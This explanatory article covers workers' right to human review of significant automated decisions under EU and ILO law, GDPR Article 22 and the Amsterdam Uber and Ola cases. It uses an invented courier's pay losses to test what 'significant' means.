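# Human review of significant automated decisions about workers: explanations, substantiated replies and the meaning of "significant"

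## What the right is and where it comes from

When workers lose pay, hours or an account because of a computer system, a right to human review of automated decisions lets them ask for the reasons and have a person look at the decision again. Several recent laws contain a version of this right, mostly for people who find work through apps. The two main texts are the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, and the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards. Such laws tend to limit the right, or its stronger parts, to decisions that affect the worker "significantly", and lawmakers have struggled to say which decisions those are.

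### Software in the manager's place

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do or support what managers do, such as assigning tasks, setting pay, evaluating people and disciplining them. The software can be simple and need not involve artificial intelligence.

Algorithmic management is common in ordinary firms. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers for the OECD in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. They asked about fifteen kinds of tool that instruct workers (by allocating schedules, for example), monitor them (by tracking location or speed) or evaluate them (by rewarding or sanctioning performance). According to the OECD's brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of the American managers worked in firms with at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European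 countries and 40% in Japan.

The OECD attributes these totals to a broad definition of adoption, which includes firms that only use software to record working time, so the totals are easy to over-read. Tools with more serious consequences are less common. Across the six countries, 14% of firms had software that sanctions poor performance, while 23% had software that rewards good performance. The managers' doubts may be more informative than the totals. Among managers whose firms use the tools, 28% said it was unclear who is accountable when a decision goes wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. These managers may be unable to explain a decision to a worker who asks about it.

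A digital labour platform is a business that uses automated systems to organise paid work by individuals through an app or website. Its workers may have no manager to ask about a decision. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)762* (2021) put the number of people working through platforms in the EU at over 28 million. Software often allocates their tasks, prices each one, sets the schedule, scores the work and imposes penalties. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that workers "often deal with the organisation almost entirely through an interface". A warehouse worker who loses a shift can at least find a supervisor, whereas a courier sees the change on a screen, and the help button may lead to another automated system.

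Employment status makes this worse. The Commission estimated that nine out of ten platforms active in the EU classified the people working through them as self-employed, which typically leaves those people outside EU labour law. Human Rights Watch (2026), which has documented platform work in several regions, describes workers with "little recourse" when a company cuts off their access to work without justification.

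### The parts of the right

The Platform Work Directive contains every part of the right, so it serves as a model for the sequence. Other laws leave out some parts or apply them to different decisions.

1. A decision that qualifies. Software must have played a large enough role in the decision, and the decision must reach the significance threshold, meaning the degree of effect on a person that triggers the right.
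2. An explanation, which is an account, oral or written, of why the platform made this particular decision about this particular person. The Platform Work Directive also entitles the worker to a contact person with whom to discuss the facts and reasons. For the gravest decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must send a written statement of reasons without waiting for the worker to ask, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect.
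3. A request for review, which comes from the worker or, where national law allows, from a representative.
4. A review, which is a fresh examination of a decision already taken. The reviewer can uphold the decision, change it or reverse it.
5. A substantiated reply, which is a written answer to the request, with grounds precise enough for the worker to check and dispute. The platform has two weeks from receiving the request.
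6. A remedy. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it cannot, offer compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future.

A worker can ask for a review without showing that the platform broke any rule, but the Directive requires the platform to correct a decision only if the decision infringes the worker's rights. A decision that is harsh or based on a poor guess may not infringe them.

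Review is also separate from the Directive's requirement that a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. That requirement applies before the decision affects the worker, and review comes afterwards. From here on, a restriction limits what a worker can do through an account, a suspension closes the account temporarily, and a deactivation (the Directive's "termination") closes it permanently.

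### From a French statute to a global treaty

The right began in data protection law, decades before app-based food delivery. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces it to a French act of 1978. A news report had revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identifier, in a system called SAFARI, and the scandal led to the act. The government's first draft restricted automated decisions only in courts and public administration. Parliament extended the rule to private bodies, so that no decision judging a person's behaviour could rest solely on an automated profile of that person. The parliamentary report warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Such systems hardly existed in France yet, and the warning drew on "crime coefficients" in the United States.

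The French rule had no significance threshold, and neither did the European Commission's first draft of a data protection directive in 1990, which copied the rule closely. Lawmakers added the threshold as they narrowed the ban. A 1992 redraft covered only decisions "adversely affecting" a person. The final text, Directive 95/46/EC of 1995, covered decisions that produced legal effects or "significantly" affected the person, and its first example of what a system might evaluate was "performance at work". During the same negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a right to learn and to challenge the information and arguments behind a detrimental automated result, which is close to the explanation and review in today's platform laws. The directive kept only part of this proposal. Its article on automated decisions included only an opportunity for people to put their point of view, as one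 example of a suitable safeguard, and a separate article gave them a right to know the logic involved in such decisions.

Its successor is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation, and Djeffal notes that scholars disagree about whether it implies one. In 2014 the European Parliament had wanted a version that also covered decisions resting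 "predominantly" on automation and that required an explanation, but Article 22 includes neither provision.

For a worker, then, Article 22 raises two obstacles. A person's involvement may take the decision outside the article altogether, even if that person leaned heavily on the software. And the effect must be significant, with no list to say what that means. (The article itself is not quite settled either. The campaign network EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes a proposal to weaken it, which a first compromise draft among member states left out.)

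The European Commission took up both obstacles on 9 December 2021, when it proposed a directive on platform work. It noted that recent court cases had shown how hard it was to separate algorithmic decisions that affect workers in a sufficiently "significant" way from those that do not. Its proposal covered decisions supported by software as well as fully automated ones, and added the contact person, the written reasons and a reply within one week. However, it still used the word "significant" in the title of the article containing the right, "Human review of significant decisions". Trade unions backed new rights over algorithmic management, while employers' organisations wanted to concentrate on enforcing existing and upcoming laws. The Commission expected the new rights, together with its measures on enforcement and traceability, to cost platforms little or nothing.

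The EU adopted the final Directive on 23 October 2024, and its member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The final text shortened the heading to "Human review" and extended the deadline for a reply from one week to two. It also moved the word "significantly" into the definition of the automated systems that the law covers, alongside a list of working conditions.

The ILO's process ran partly in parallel. Its governing body put platform work on the agenda in 2023, and delegates of governments, employers and workers negotiated in two rounds, in 2025 and 2026. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference in Geneva adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States and New Zealand were among those voting against, and that the United Kingdom, Argentina and Chile were among those abstaining. The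 Convention brings back the phrase "significant decisions" for its right to a written explanation, and provides for review of decisions that lead to any of a short list of outcomes.

Delegates in Geneva adopted the ILO treaty by a large majority, but the vote alone gives workers no rights. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it enters into force twelve months after the second ratification. Delegates also meant to adopt a recommendation, a non-binding text with more detailed guidance on applying the treaty, but ran out of time. Governments that ratify will therefore have to decide what "significant" means without that guidance.

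### An invented courier

Definitions of this kind are easier to compare when applied to the same example, so here is an invented one. A courier works 25 hours a week for a food delivery platform. Over four weeks she delivers 240 orders at €4.50 each and earns €1,080. Six separate things happen to her, and any loss in pay is measured against her earnings for those four weeks.

| Event | What happens | Effect on her |
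|---|---|---|
| (a) | The app changes her route | One trip takes four minutes longer |
| (b) | Pay per order falls from €4.50 to €4.35 | She loses €36 over four weeks |
| (c) | Her slot for booking shifts moves later, and her hours fall from 25 to 18 a week | She loses about €300 over four weeks |
| (d) | A long-distance delivery, priced at €12 and not among the 240, goes unpaid | She loses €12 |
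| (e) | A failed face check locks her account | She cannot work through it for 48 hours |
| (f) | A fraud score closes her account | She can no longer work through it at all |

The booking slot is the time at which the app lets her choose her hours; couriers with earlier slots choose first. The face check compares a new photograph of her with one on file. The fraud score is the software's estimate of how likely she is to be cheating the platform. The €300 figure is based on her continuing to deliver 2.4 orders an hour.

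## Who is covered, and when a decision counts as automated

Before the courier can argue about whether her losses are significant, she has to meet two other conditions. Software must have played a large enough part in the decision, and she must belong to the group of people the law covers. If she fails to meet either condition, her claim fails, even if she lost all her work on the platform because of the decision.

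### How much automation is enough

In event (f), a fraud score closes the courier's account. The software might close it with nobody involved. An employee might have to click a button to confirm each closure, and might click it every time. Or an investigator might read the courier's delivery records, phone her and sometimes keep the account open. The courier sees the same message in each case, but her rights may differ.

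Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so it plainly applies when nobody is involved. The Dutch data protection authority relied on it in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems locked drivers out between 2018 and 2022, temporarily on suspicion of fraud and permanently when their customer ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French authority that first received the drivers' complaint, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

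Uber said it would appeal, and part of its response is that people were involved. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's statement that its policies include human reviews. In a news report carried by Euronext, Uber adds that it never automated permanent deactivations. If a court believed this, it could hold that those deactivations fall outside Article 22 without considering whether the drivers deserved them. Even modest human involvement can be enough. Potocka-Sionek's *Gestión de algoritmos. El caso del trabajo en plataformas* (2024) notes that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that one system at the ride-hailing company Ola was not solely automated because staff would contact passengers. A "solely" test therefore gives platforms a reason to add a person to the process even if that person does very little.

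The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) weakened that incentive in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA maintained that only the lender had made a decision.

The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The calculation was automated, and it seriously affected the applicant because a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). A score is therefore itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract (quoted by Michalsons). The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the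 lender's final step had counted, the applicant could have asked only the lender to explain the score, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The SCHUFA ruling could matter to any manager who follows software recommendations. According to OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), the ruling means that a decision can be automated even if a human takes part, provided the human has no real influence on the outcome. Its example is an employer who uses software to sort employees for promotion and merely "rubber stamps" the result. Extending the ruling this way is plausible but untested. In SCHUFA one company produced the score and another acted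 on it, and the Court wanted to avoid a gap in which neither was responsible. That gap does not arise when an employer runs its own software, because the employer both produces the score and makes the final decision. But the employee is in much the same position as the loan applicant, since a score has settled the matter before any person looks at it.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. An employee who confirms every closure without reading it would probably not count as meaningful involvement. California has added an intermediate trigger for ordinary employers. From July 2027, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an employer that relies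 "primarily" on software output to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate that output.

According to Wolters Kluwer's summary, the rights to an explanation and a review in Convention No. 193 apply when an automated system "generates" a decision. That word doesn't rule out human involvement, so a decision might still qualify after a manager has signed it. It is harder to apply the word to a decision that a manager reached by weighing an automated score against other evidence.

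The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers the widest range of decisions. Article 11 applies to any decision "taken or supported" by an automated decision-making system, including one made by an investigator who reads a fraud score before phoning the courier. Potocka-Sionek points out that human involvement is typical in algorithmic management, and that a rule that applies regardless of the level of automation avoids technical disputes over whether a decision was fully or partly automated.

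The Directive does not specify how much a system must contribute to a decision to count as supporting it. Even a dashboard that a manager glances at before deciding on other grounds has arguably supported the decision. Unlike Article 10, on human oversight, Article 11 does not mention automated monitoring systems, which the Directive defines separately. But software whose output feeds into a decision also fits the definition of a decision-making system, so a platform would seem to have a weak defence if it argued that its rating software only monitors couriers.

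Whether event (f) meets each test depends on how the platform arranged the closure:

| Wording | Nobody involved | Employee confirms every closure | Investigator weighs the score against other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" (GDPR) | Yes | Arguable since SCHUFA | No |
| No "meaningful human involvement" (UK) | Yes | Probably | No |
| "Generates" (Convention No. 193) | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
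| "Taken or supported" (Platform Work Directive) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The word "supported" matters because the Directive also requires a human being to take any decision to close an account. If the right to review applied only to "solely" automated decisions, it would not cover any lawful account closure.

The proposal to weaken Article 22, which EDRi opposes, is part of the European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025. The proposal would let organisations rely on the exception for contracts even where a person could have taken the decision, so a company could more easily defend an automatic closure as part of running its contracts. The member states' first compromise draft omits this change, and the current wording stands unless the member states and the European Parliament agree to change it.

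### What counts as a decision

Each of these tests assumes that someone or something made a decision, which can be a problem. In event (d), if the courier's €12 never arrives because the software failed to register the delivery, nobody has decided to withhold it. The European Union's lawmakers seem to have had such cases in mind. Recital 49, in the Directive's preamble, describes a right to an explanation for "a decision, the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". Article 11, however, refers only to "any decision".

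Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law, but they cannot add a right that the articles leave out. A "set of decisions" should be easy to fit under Article 11, since each one is already a decision under that article. The "lack of a decision" is harder, because a court would have to read "decision" to include the absence of one. It might do so by treating non-payment as a decision to refuse payment, whatever the software did or failed to do.

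A freelancer whose work slowly disappears is a harder case. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes people on online marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork whose accounts stay open for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. Upwork's Job Success Score, for example, affects where a freelancer appears in search results. Each client search produces a new ranking, and any single ranking makes almost no difference.

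An invented example shows what such a freelancer would need to know. Suppose an illustrator received ten invitations in March and two in June. In March, 400 client searches matched her profile, and she appeared on the first page of results in 300 of them. In June she appeared there only 60 times. If 400 searches still matched her profile in June, the share that put her on the first page fell from 75% to 15%, and the ranking is the likely cause. If only 80 searches matched it, the share was still 75%, and demand had fallen. Either way, she received one invitation for every 30 first-page appearances in both months, and she can see only that her invitations fell from ten to two.

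The platform holds the figures that would settle this. Wang proposes that useful records would link changes in ranking or eligibility to dates, job categories and the work available at the time. A reviewer could then compare similar periods and check whether the platform had recorded a rating correctly. Without such records, a right to have a "set of decisions" explained would not help the illustrator much, because she could not even find out whether she has a complaint against the platform or has lost clients.

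She might make the more ambitious argument that a low ranking restricts her account, since Recital 46 counts limited access "to work assignments" as a restriction. The platform would then have to give her a written statement of reasons by the day the restriction takes effect, and a person would have to take the decision. But no marketplace could have a person approve every page of search results, and a gradual fall in ranking has no single day on which it takes effect. Courts will probably look for something more definite, such as a setting that excludes her from a whole category of jobs.

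### Self-employed people and business users

Most EU labour law would not help the illustrator, because she is self-employed. The Directive's rules on algorithmic management, however, apply to anyone who performs platform work, whatever the contract says. The reason, according to Recital 54, is that automated systems affect the personal data and earning opportunities of self-employed people in much the same way as those of employees. Potocka-Sionek notes that the Directive rests on two EU treaty powers, one over working conditions and one over data protection. Lawmakers used the data protection power to extend these rules to self-employed people, while the rights on health and safety and on consultation remain for employees only.

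Because of this legal basis, a representative can request a review on behalf of self-employed people only "with regard to the protection of their personal data", and only where national law allows such requests. Potocka-Sionek points out that the Directive's limits on data processing and its transparency rules extend to applicants going through a selection procedure, but its rules on human oversight do not. Article 11 does not extend to them either, even though the Directive's definition of automated systems covers recruitment decisions. Member states must give people who work through a subcontractor the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly.

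Article 11(5) takes the right to review away from some of the self-employed people whom the Directive otherwise covers. It excludes "business users" as defined in Regulation (EU) 2019/1150, a law on how online platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. An individual is a business user if she acts "in a commercial or professional capacity" and offers goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. Potocka-Sionek observes that business users tend to overlap with genuinely self-employed platform workers, and concludes that the right may in effect be limited to employees.

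That conclusion is partly open to challenge, because the definition requires the customers to be consumers. An illustrator whose clients are all companies does not meet it, but a handyman who finds households through an app probably does. The courier can argue that she offers nothing to consumers herself, because the platform sets the price and sells the delivery, and she carries it out. She could also argue that she is an employee. The Directive presumes an employment relationship where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform has the burden of proving otherwise. As an employee she would not be trading on her own account, so the exclusion should not apply to her.

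Business users have some protection under Regulation 2019/1150, which, as Wang explains, requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters and provide complaint procedures. The disclosure could help a freelancer whose search ranking is falling, although platforms need not reveal details that would let people manipulate the results. The complaint procedure is looser than the Directive's, since it requires an answer within a reasonable time rather than two weeks, and small platforms need not have one. Because the exclusion removes only Article 11, a human must still take any decision to close a business user's account.

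The digital omnibus would also repeal Regulation 2019/1150, and the effect on these people depends on how lawmakers draft the repeal. If the definition survives only as a cross-reference, business users could remain outside Article 11 after losing the complaint procedure that was supposed to replace it. They could argue that the exclusion no longer has a basis, because recital 54 justifies it on the ground that the Regulation's own provisions on review "should prevail", and those provisions would have been repealed. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by deleting Article 11(5), or by keeping the complaint procedure in force as long as the exclusion applies.

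### Employees in ordinary firms

A warehouse worker or call-centre agent has no equivalent of Article 11 in EU law. Wolters Kluwer argues that Convention No. 193 should serve as a benchmark for such employees too, in an argument with roughly these steps:

1. People need an explanation and a review when software materially shapes a decision about their work, pay, discipline or job and they know little about the data or criteria behind it.
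2. Many employees in ordinary firms are in that position.
3. Labour law should follow the vulnerability of the worker, and not the business model of the employer.
4. Existing law gives these employees no comparable right.
5. They should therefore have a similar one.

The number of employees in that position varies widely by country. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) found that 81.3% of respondents in British telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with software that judges the emotion in a conversation. Union representatives said these scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct mistakes and workers could challenge their scores, which is some evidence that review matters to employees as well.

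*The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) cites the OECD's survey of managers, which found that 67% of American firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. The case for a right to review of automated punishments is therefore much more urgent in the United States. In Europe, the stronger examples concern monitoring, schedules and pay. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, which found that 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies already use AI or algorithmic management.

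Aloisi and De Stefano also support the claim that existing law leaves a gap. The EU's AI Act classes many employment systems as high-risk, but it does not cover simpler software that falls outside its definition of AI. A system can also comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from vulnerability to legal rights. Wolters Kluwer draws this step from the legal scholar Guy Davidov, who holds that labour protections should follow their purposes, but also cites David Cabrelli's caution that labour law has several justifications. Employees in ordinary firms may already have ways to appeal, and these may justify different thresholds or remedies. OnLabor notes that employers in most EU countries need a valid ground for dismissal. The Directive does not affect existing disciplinary and dismissal procedures.

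This objection is strongest for the most serious decisions, because an employee whom software has marked for dismissal can often make the employer justify the dismissal in court. It is much weaker for a lower call score or a worse shift, which dismissal law does not cover. A supervisor may hear the complaint, but the OECD's survey suggests that the supervisor may not be able to follow the software's logic either. So the objection may support different rules for employees, with a lighter procedure where a good one already exists, but it does not show that they can do without an explanation.

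The European Commission may soon propose similar rules in its Quality Jobs Act. It had not published a formal proposal by 9 December 2026, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, expected one on 15 December. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that a leaked draft bans algorithms from firing workers and lets unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. Reviewing a system at a union's request might correct more errors at once than reviewing a single decision about pay or shifts at a worker's request, but an employee without an active union could get nothing from it. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to include enforceable rights to independent human review. Stanciuc cautions that the Commission can still change the text before adopting it, and it would then have to pass through the Parliament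 and the member states.

### Where platform workers can use the right

Even platform workers in the EU mostly still have to wait for these protections. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that on 1 December 2026, a day before the Directive's deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary legislation. About half of the other 24 states were debating bills. France's labour minister had said that the country would be late, and eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. States can act without waiting for the EU, however. Potocka-Sionek notes that Croatian labour law has required platforms since January 2024 to appoint a person who reviews automated decisions at a worker's request. Convention No. 193 is further from taking effect, since Wang found no ratifications by early November.

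The delay matters because a worker normally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but neither gives the courier a reply within two weeks. If she works in Berlin and loses her account in December 2026, she will have to rely mainly on the GDPR, and the platform can still argue that the decision was not solely automated because an employee clicked the button.

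## What "significant" means when the law leaves it open

Even if the law covers the courier and no employee had a real say in the decision, she still has to show that the decision affected her enough. The GDPR and UK law both use an open standard, a threshold stated in general words that regulators and courts apply case by case. Closing her account (event (f)) would meet almost any version of that standard and a four-minute detour would meet almost none, but the cases in between, where she loses €36, €12 or €300, are harder to decide.

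### Legal effects and "similarly significant" ones

The GDPR does not define "legal effects" or "similarly significantly", the phrases used in Article 22. The usual starting point for interpreting them is the WP251 guidelines, which the EU's national data protection authorities adopted together in 2017 and revised in 2018.

The authorities describe a legal effect as a change to someone's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. Their examples include cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing entry to a country. CIPL (2017), a policy centre that commented on the draft from industry's side, agreed that "legal effect" is the easier of the two terms to apply.

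The legal-effect test also has no minimum, so a smaller loss can be easier to bring within the law than a larger one. In event (d), the courier completes a delivery and the platform does not pay her the €12. If her contract entitles her to that money, the refusal affects a contractual right, and she has a good argument that it qualifies even though €12 is 1.1% of her earnings. In event (c), a later booking slot costs her about €300, or 28% of her earnings. But if her contract promises no particular hours, none of her rights has changed, and she has to argue that the effect was "similarly significant".

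For that second route, the authorities say that an effect must be "sufficiently great or important to be worthy of attention". The decision must have the potential to do at least one of these things:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on her;
- at its most extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

The first criterion is circular because it explains "significantly affects" by repeating the phrase. The authorities concede that it is difficult to be precise, so they give examples, such as decisions that affect someone's eligibility for credit, deny them an employment opportunity or put them at a serious disadvantage.

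Still, the guidelines help workers in some ways. A decision needs to meet only one of the criteria. It must have the "potential" for such an effect, so a worker doesn't have to prove that the effect has already happened. The authorities also accept that something with little impact on most people may significantly affect someone in a vulnerable position, such as a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans.

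The word "similarly", which was not in the 1995 directive, weakens her case because the authorities take it to mean that the effect must be comparable to a legal one. That is a strange measure, since legal effects range from an unpaid €12 to a refusal of citizenship.

The UK has kept the same two tests under a new name. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a "significant decision" has a legal effect or a "similarly significant effect" on a person. If such a decision is also solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has described a similarly significant effect as an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices. This is close to the first European criterion, so a British courier with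 a worse booking slot faces much the same uncertainty.

### The Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola

Courts in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European seat, have applied these words to several work systems. Hiessl (2022), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, reports that drivers' associations chose the city for a series of test cases, each on behalf of a few drivers from the UK and Portugal. The associations included the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data.

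In the first case, decided by default in February 2021, the Amsterdam district court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers who said that an algorithm had dismissed them. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), Uber's systems had linked some of them to irregular trips and others to software for manipulating the app, and the drivers received no further explanation and had no chance to appeal. Uber did not appear in court and later said it had not known about the proceedings. The judgment is therefore weak evidence of how a court would rule after hearing both sides.

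The same court decided the next three cases on 11 March 2021. In two, one against Uber and one against Ola, drivers wanted data that would help prove they were employees. In the third, drivers contested the closure of their Uber accounts. The drivers in all three cases asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, a right under Article 15 of the GDPR. The court limited that right to decisions covered by Article 22, so the drivers had to show that the decisions were solely automated and had a legal or similarly significant effect.

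The drivers mostly failed to show that the automated decisions affected them significantly. According to Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, the court found that the drivers had not adequately argued this about Uber's matching of drivers with passengers. It reached a similar conclusion about three of Ola's systems: the one that assigned trips, the one that detected irregularities and the "earnings profile", which influenced drivers' bonuses. The court accepted that Ola's systems had some effect on drivers' behaviour, but found that the drivers had not proved the effect was legal or similarly significant.

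They did succeed on Ola's penalties and deductions. Ola's software charged drivers for rides it classified as invalid. The court held that this was significant because it affected the driver's rights under the agreement with Ola, and ordered the company to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision. According to Gellert and colleagues, the size of a deduction did not matter to the court's reasoning. This supports the courier's argument about her €12.

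The claims over account closures failed for a different reason. Uber said that a team of employees took each decision after receiving a fraud signal from the software. The drivers did not contest this, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proved. The closures therefore did not count as solely automated decisions, so their effect on the drivers could not change the outcome.

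On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned all three judgments and ruled for the drivers, except for one whose request it refused. It did not make the legal test any easier. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the appeals, that the court also limited the right to information about a system's logic to decisions that meet Article 22. But more systems passed the test. Lomas (2023) reports in *The Netherlands* that they included ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings, fraud scores and account deactivation.

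| System | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ride matching (Uber and Ola) | Significant effect not shown | Meets the test |
| Pricing (Uber) | No finding of a significant effect | Meets the test |
| Driver ratings (Uber) | No finding of a significant effect | Meets the test |
| Earnings profile (Ola) | Significant effect not shown | Ola must explain its use |
| Fraud score (Ola) | No finding of a significant effect | Meets the test |
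| Penalties and deductions (Ola) | Significant, because they affect contractual rights | Drivers had already won this point |
| Account deactivation (Uber) | Not solely automated | Meets the test |

The two courts seem to have differed mainly over what the drivers had to prove. The district court looked for a demonstrated effect from each system and did not find one. According to the summary of its deactivation ruling in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that automated decisions can seriously affect a person's finances or employment, which is closer to the "potential" in the guidelines. A system that hands out rides or sets fares obviously has the potential to change what a driver earns, even before anyone has measured the change.

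Proof also decided the deactivation case. The court used the guidelines to define meaningful human involvement as review by someone with the qualifications, information and authority to reach a decision on all the relevant evidence. Hiessl explains that the drivers only had to make a plausible initial case that no such review had taken place, and Uber then had to rebut it to a demanding standard. The drivers could say that nobody had contacted or heard them. Uber replied that a risk team in Krakow had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in WageIndicator's summary. The court had no example of the team contacting a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

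The drivers then had to go to court to enforce the ruling. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two of them the information the Court of Appeal had ordered. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) puts the penalties at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each additional day of delay. According to Personnel Today, Uber had argued that it was protecting trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions. The judge did not accept that the failure to comply was minor.

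The Dutch data protection authority's fine of August 2026 also covered temporary lockouts. If the fine is upheld on Uber's planned appeal, the courier's 48-hour lockout in event (e) will be easier to bring within Article 22, although a lockout after a failed face check may be shorter than one during a fraud investigation.

### Five different measures in one word

Courts can disagree about "significant" partly because the word combines several measures, and a decision can score high on one and low on another. For the courier, three of them look like this:

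| Event | Share of four weeks' earnings | Duration | Can the platform undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Longer route | Under 0.1% | One trip | No, the time has gone |
| (b) Lower pay per order | 3.3% | Until the rate changes | Yes, with back pay |
| (c) Later booking slot | 28% | Until the slot moves back | Future hours only |
| (d) Unpaid delivery | 1.1% | Once | Yes, by paying |
| (e) Locked account | About 7%, if she spreads her hours evenly | 48 hours | Access, but not the lost shifts |
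| (f) Closed account | 100% | Permanent | Access, but not the lost shifts |

A decision with a small but lasting effect can cost a worker more than one with a large but brief effect. The lockout stops all her work on the platform for two days and costs her about €77. The lower pay per order costs her €9 a week, which she might not notice, but by the ninth week it has cost her more than the lockout. The guidelines give some support for treating both decisions as significant, since a decision can qualify by changing someone's circumstances or by lasting a long time.

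Reversibility matters because an early review is more useful when an effect is hard to undo, which is a reason to hold one even if the amount is modest. The platform can repay the €12 in a month and leave her little worse off, but it cannot give back the Friday evenings on which she had no slot. It could compensate her for them only after someone had estimated what she would have earned.

Her dependence on the income matters too. Losing €300 may mean that she cannot pay her rent if the €1,080 is all she has, but it is under 9% of her total income if she also earns €2,400 elsewhere. A platform's actions can also affect what a worker earns on other platforms. Hiessl describes how London's transport authority withdrew drivers' private hire licences, without investigating further, after operators (mostly Uber) reported the drivers for fraud. Without a licence, they could not drive for any other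 platform either, so counting only their Uber earnings would have underestimated the harm. Courts ordered the authority to reinstate the licences in 2021.

The remaining choice is whether to judge a decision by its effect on a typical worker or on the worker concerned. A typical-worker test is easier to apply, because the platform can decide in advance that a loss of seven hours a week counts. The courier also does not have to describe her rent and other jobs to a company she is in dispute with. But the test would miss a courier who works only on Fridays and Saturdays and loses a whole week's income to a 48-hour lockout. Under the guidelines, her loss could count, because an effect can be significant for some people even if it is slight for most. A sensible compromise would be to treat a decision as significant if it would seriously affect a typical worker, and to let an individual show that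 her position is worse.

### Fifteen cents, 240 times

In event (b), the answer depends on what one counts. The platform cuts the courier's pay per order from €4.50 to €4.35. Fifteen cents is trivial, and a platform that compared it with her €1,080 would get about 0.014%. But she delivers 240 orders in those four weeks:

240 × €0.15 = €36

€36 ÷ €1,080 = 3.3%

The figure of 0.014% is misleading because it compares the loss on one order with the income from 240. Fifteen cents is 3.3% of the pay for a single order. That percentage stays the same however long the cut lasts, but the total loss grows, reaching €468 over a year of thirteen 240-order periods.

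Neither the GDPR nor the guidelines give a percentage at which a loss becomes significant. An employee would probably expect an explanation if her salary fell by 3.3%, but that does not settle whether the cut's effect is comparable to a legal effect. The courier's better argument may be that the cut is prolonged.

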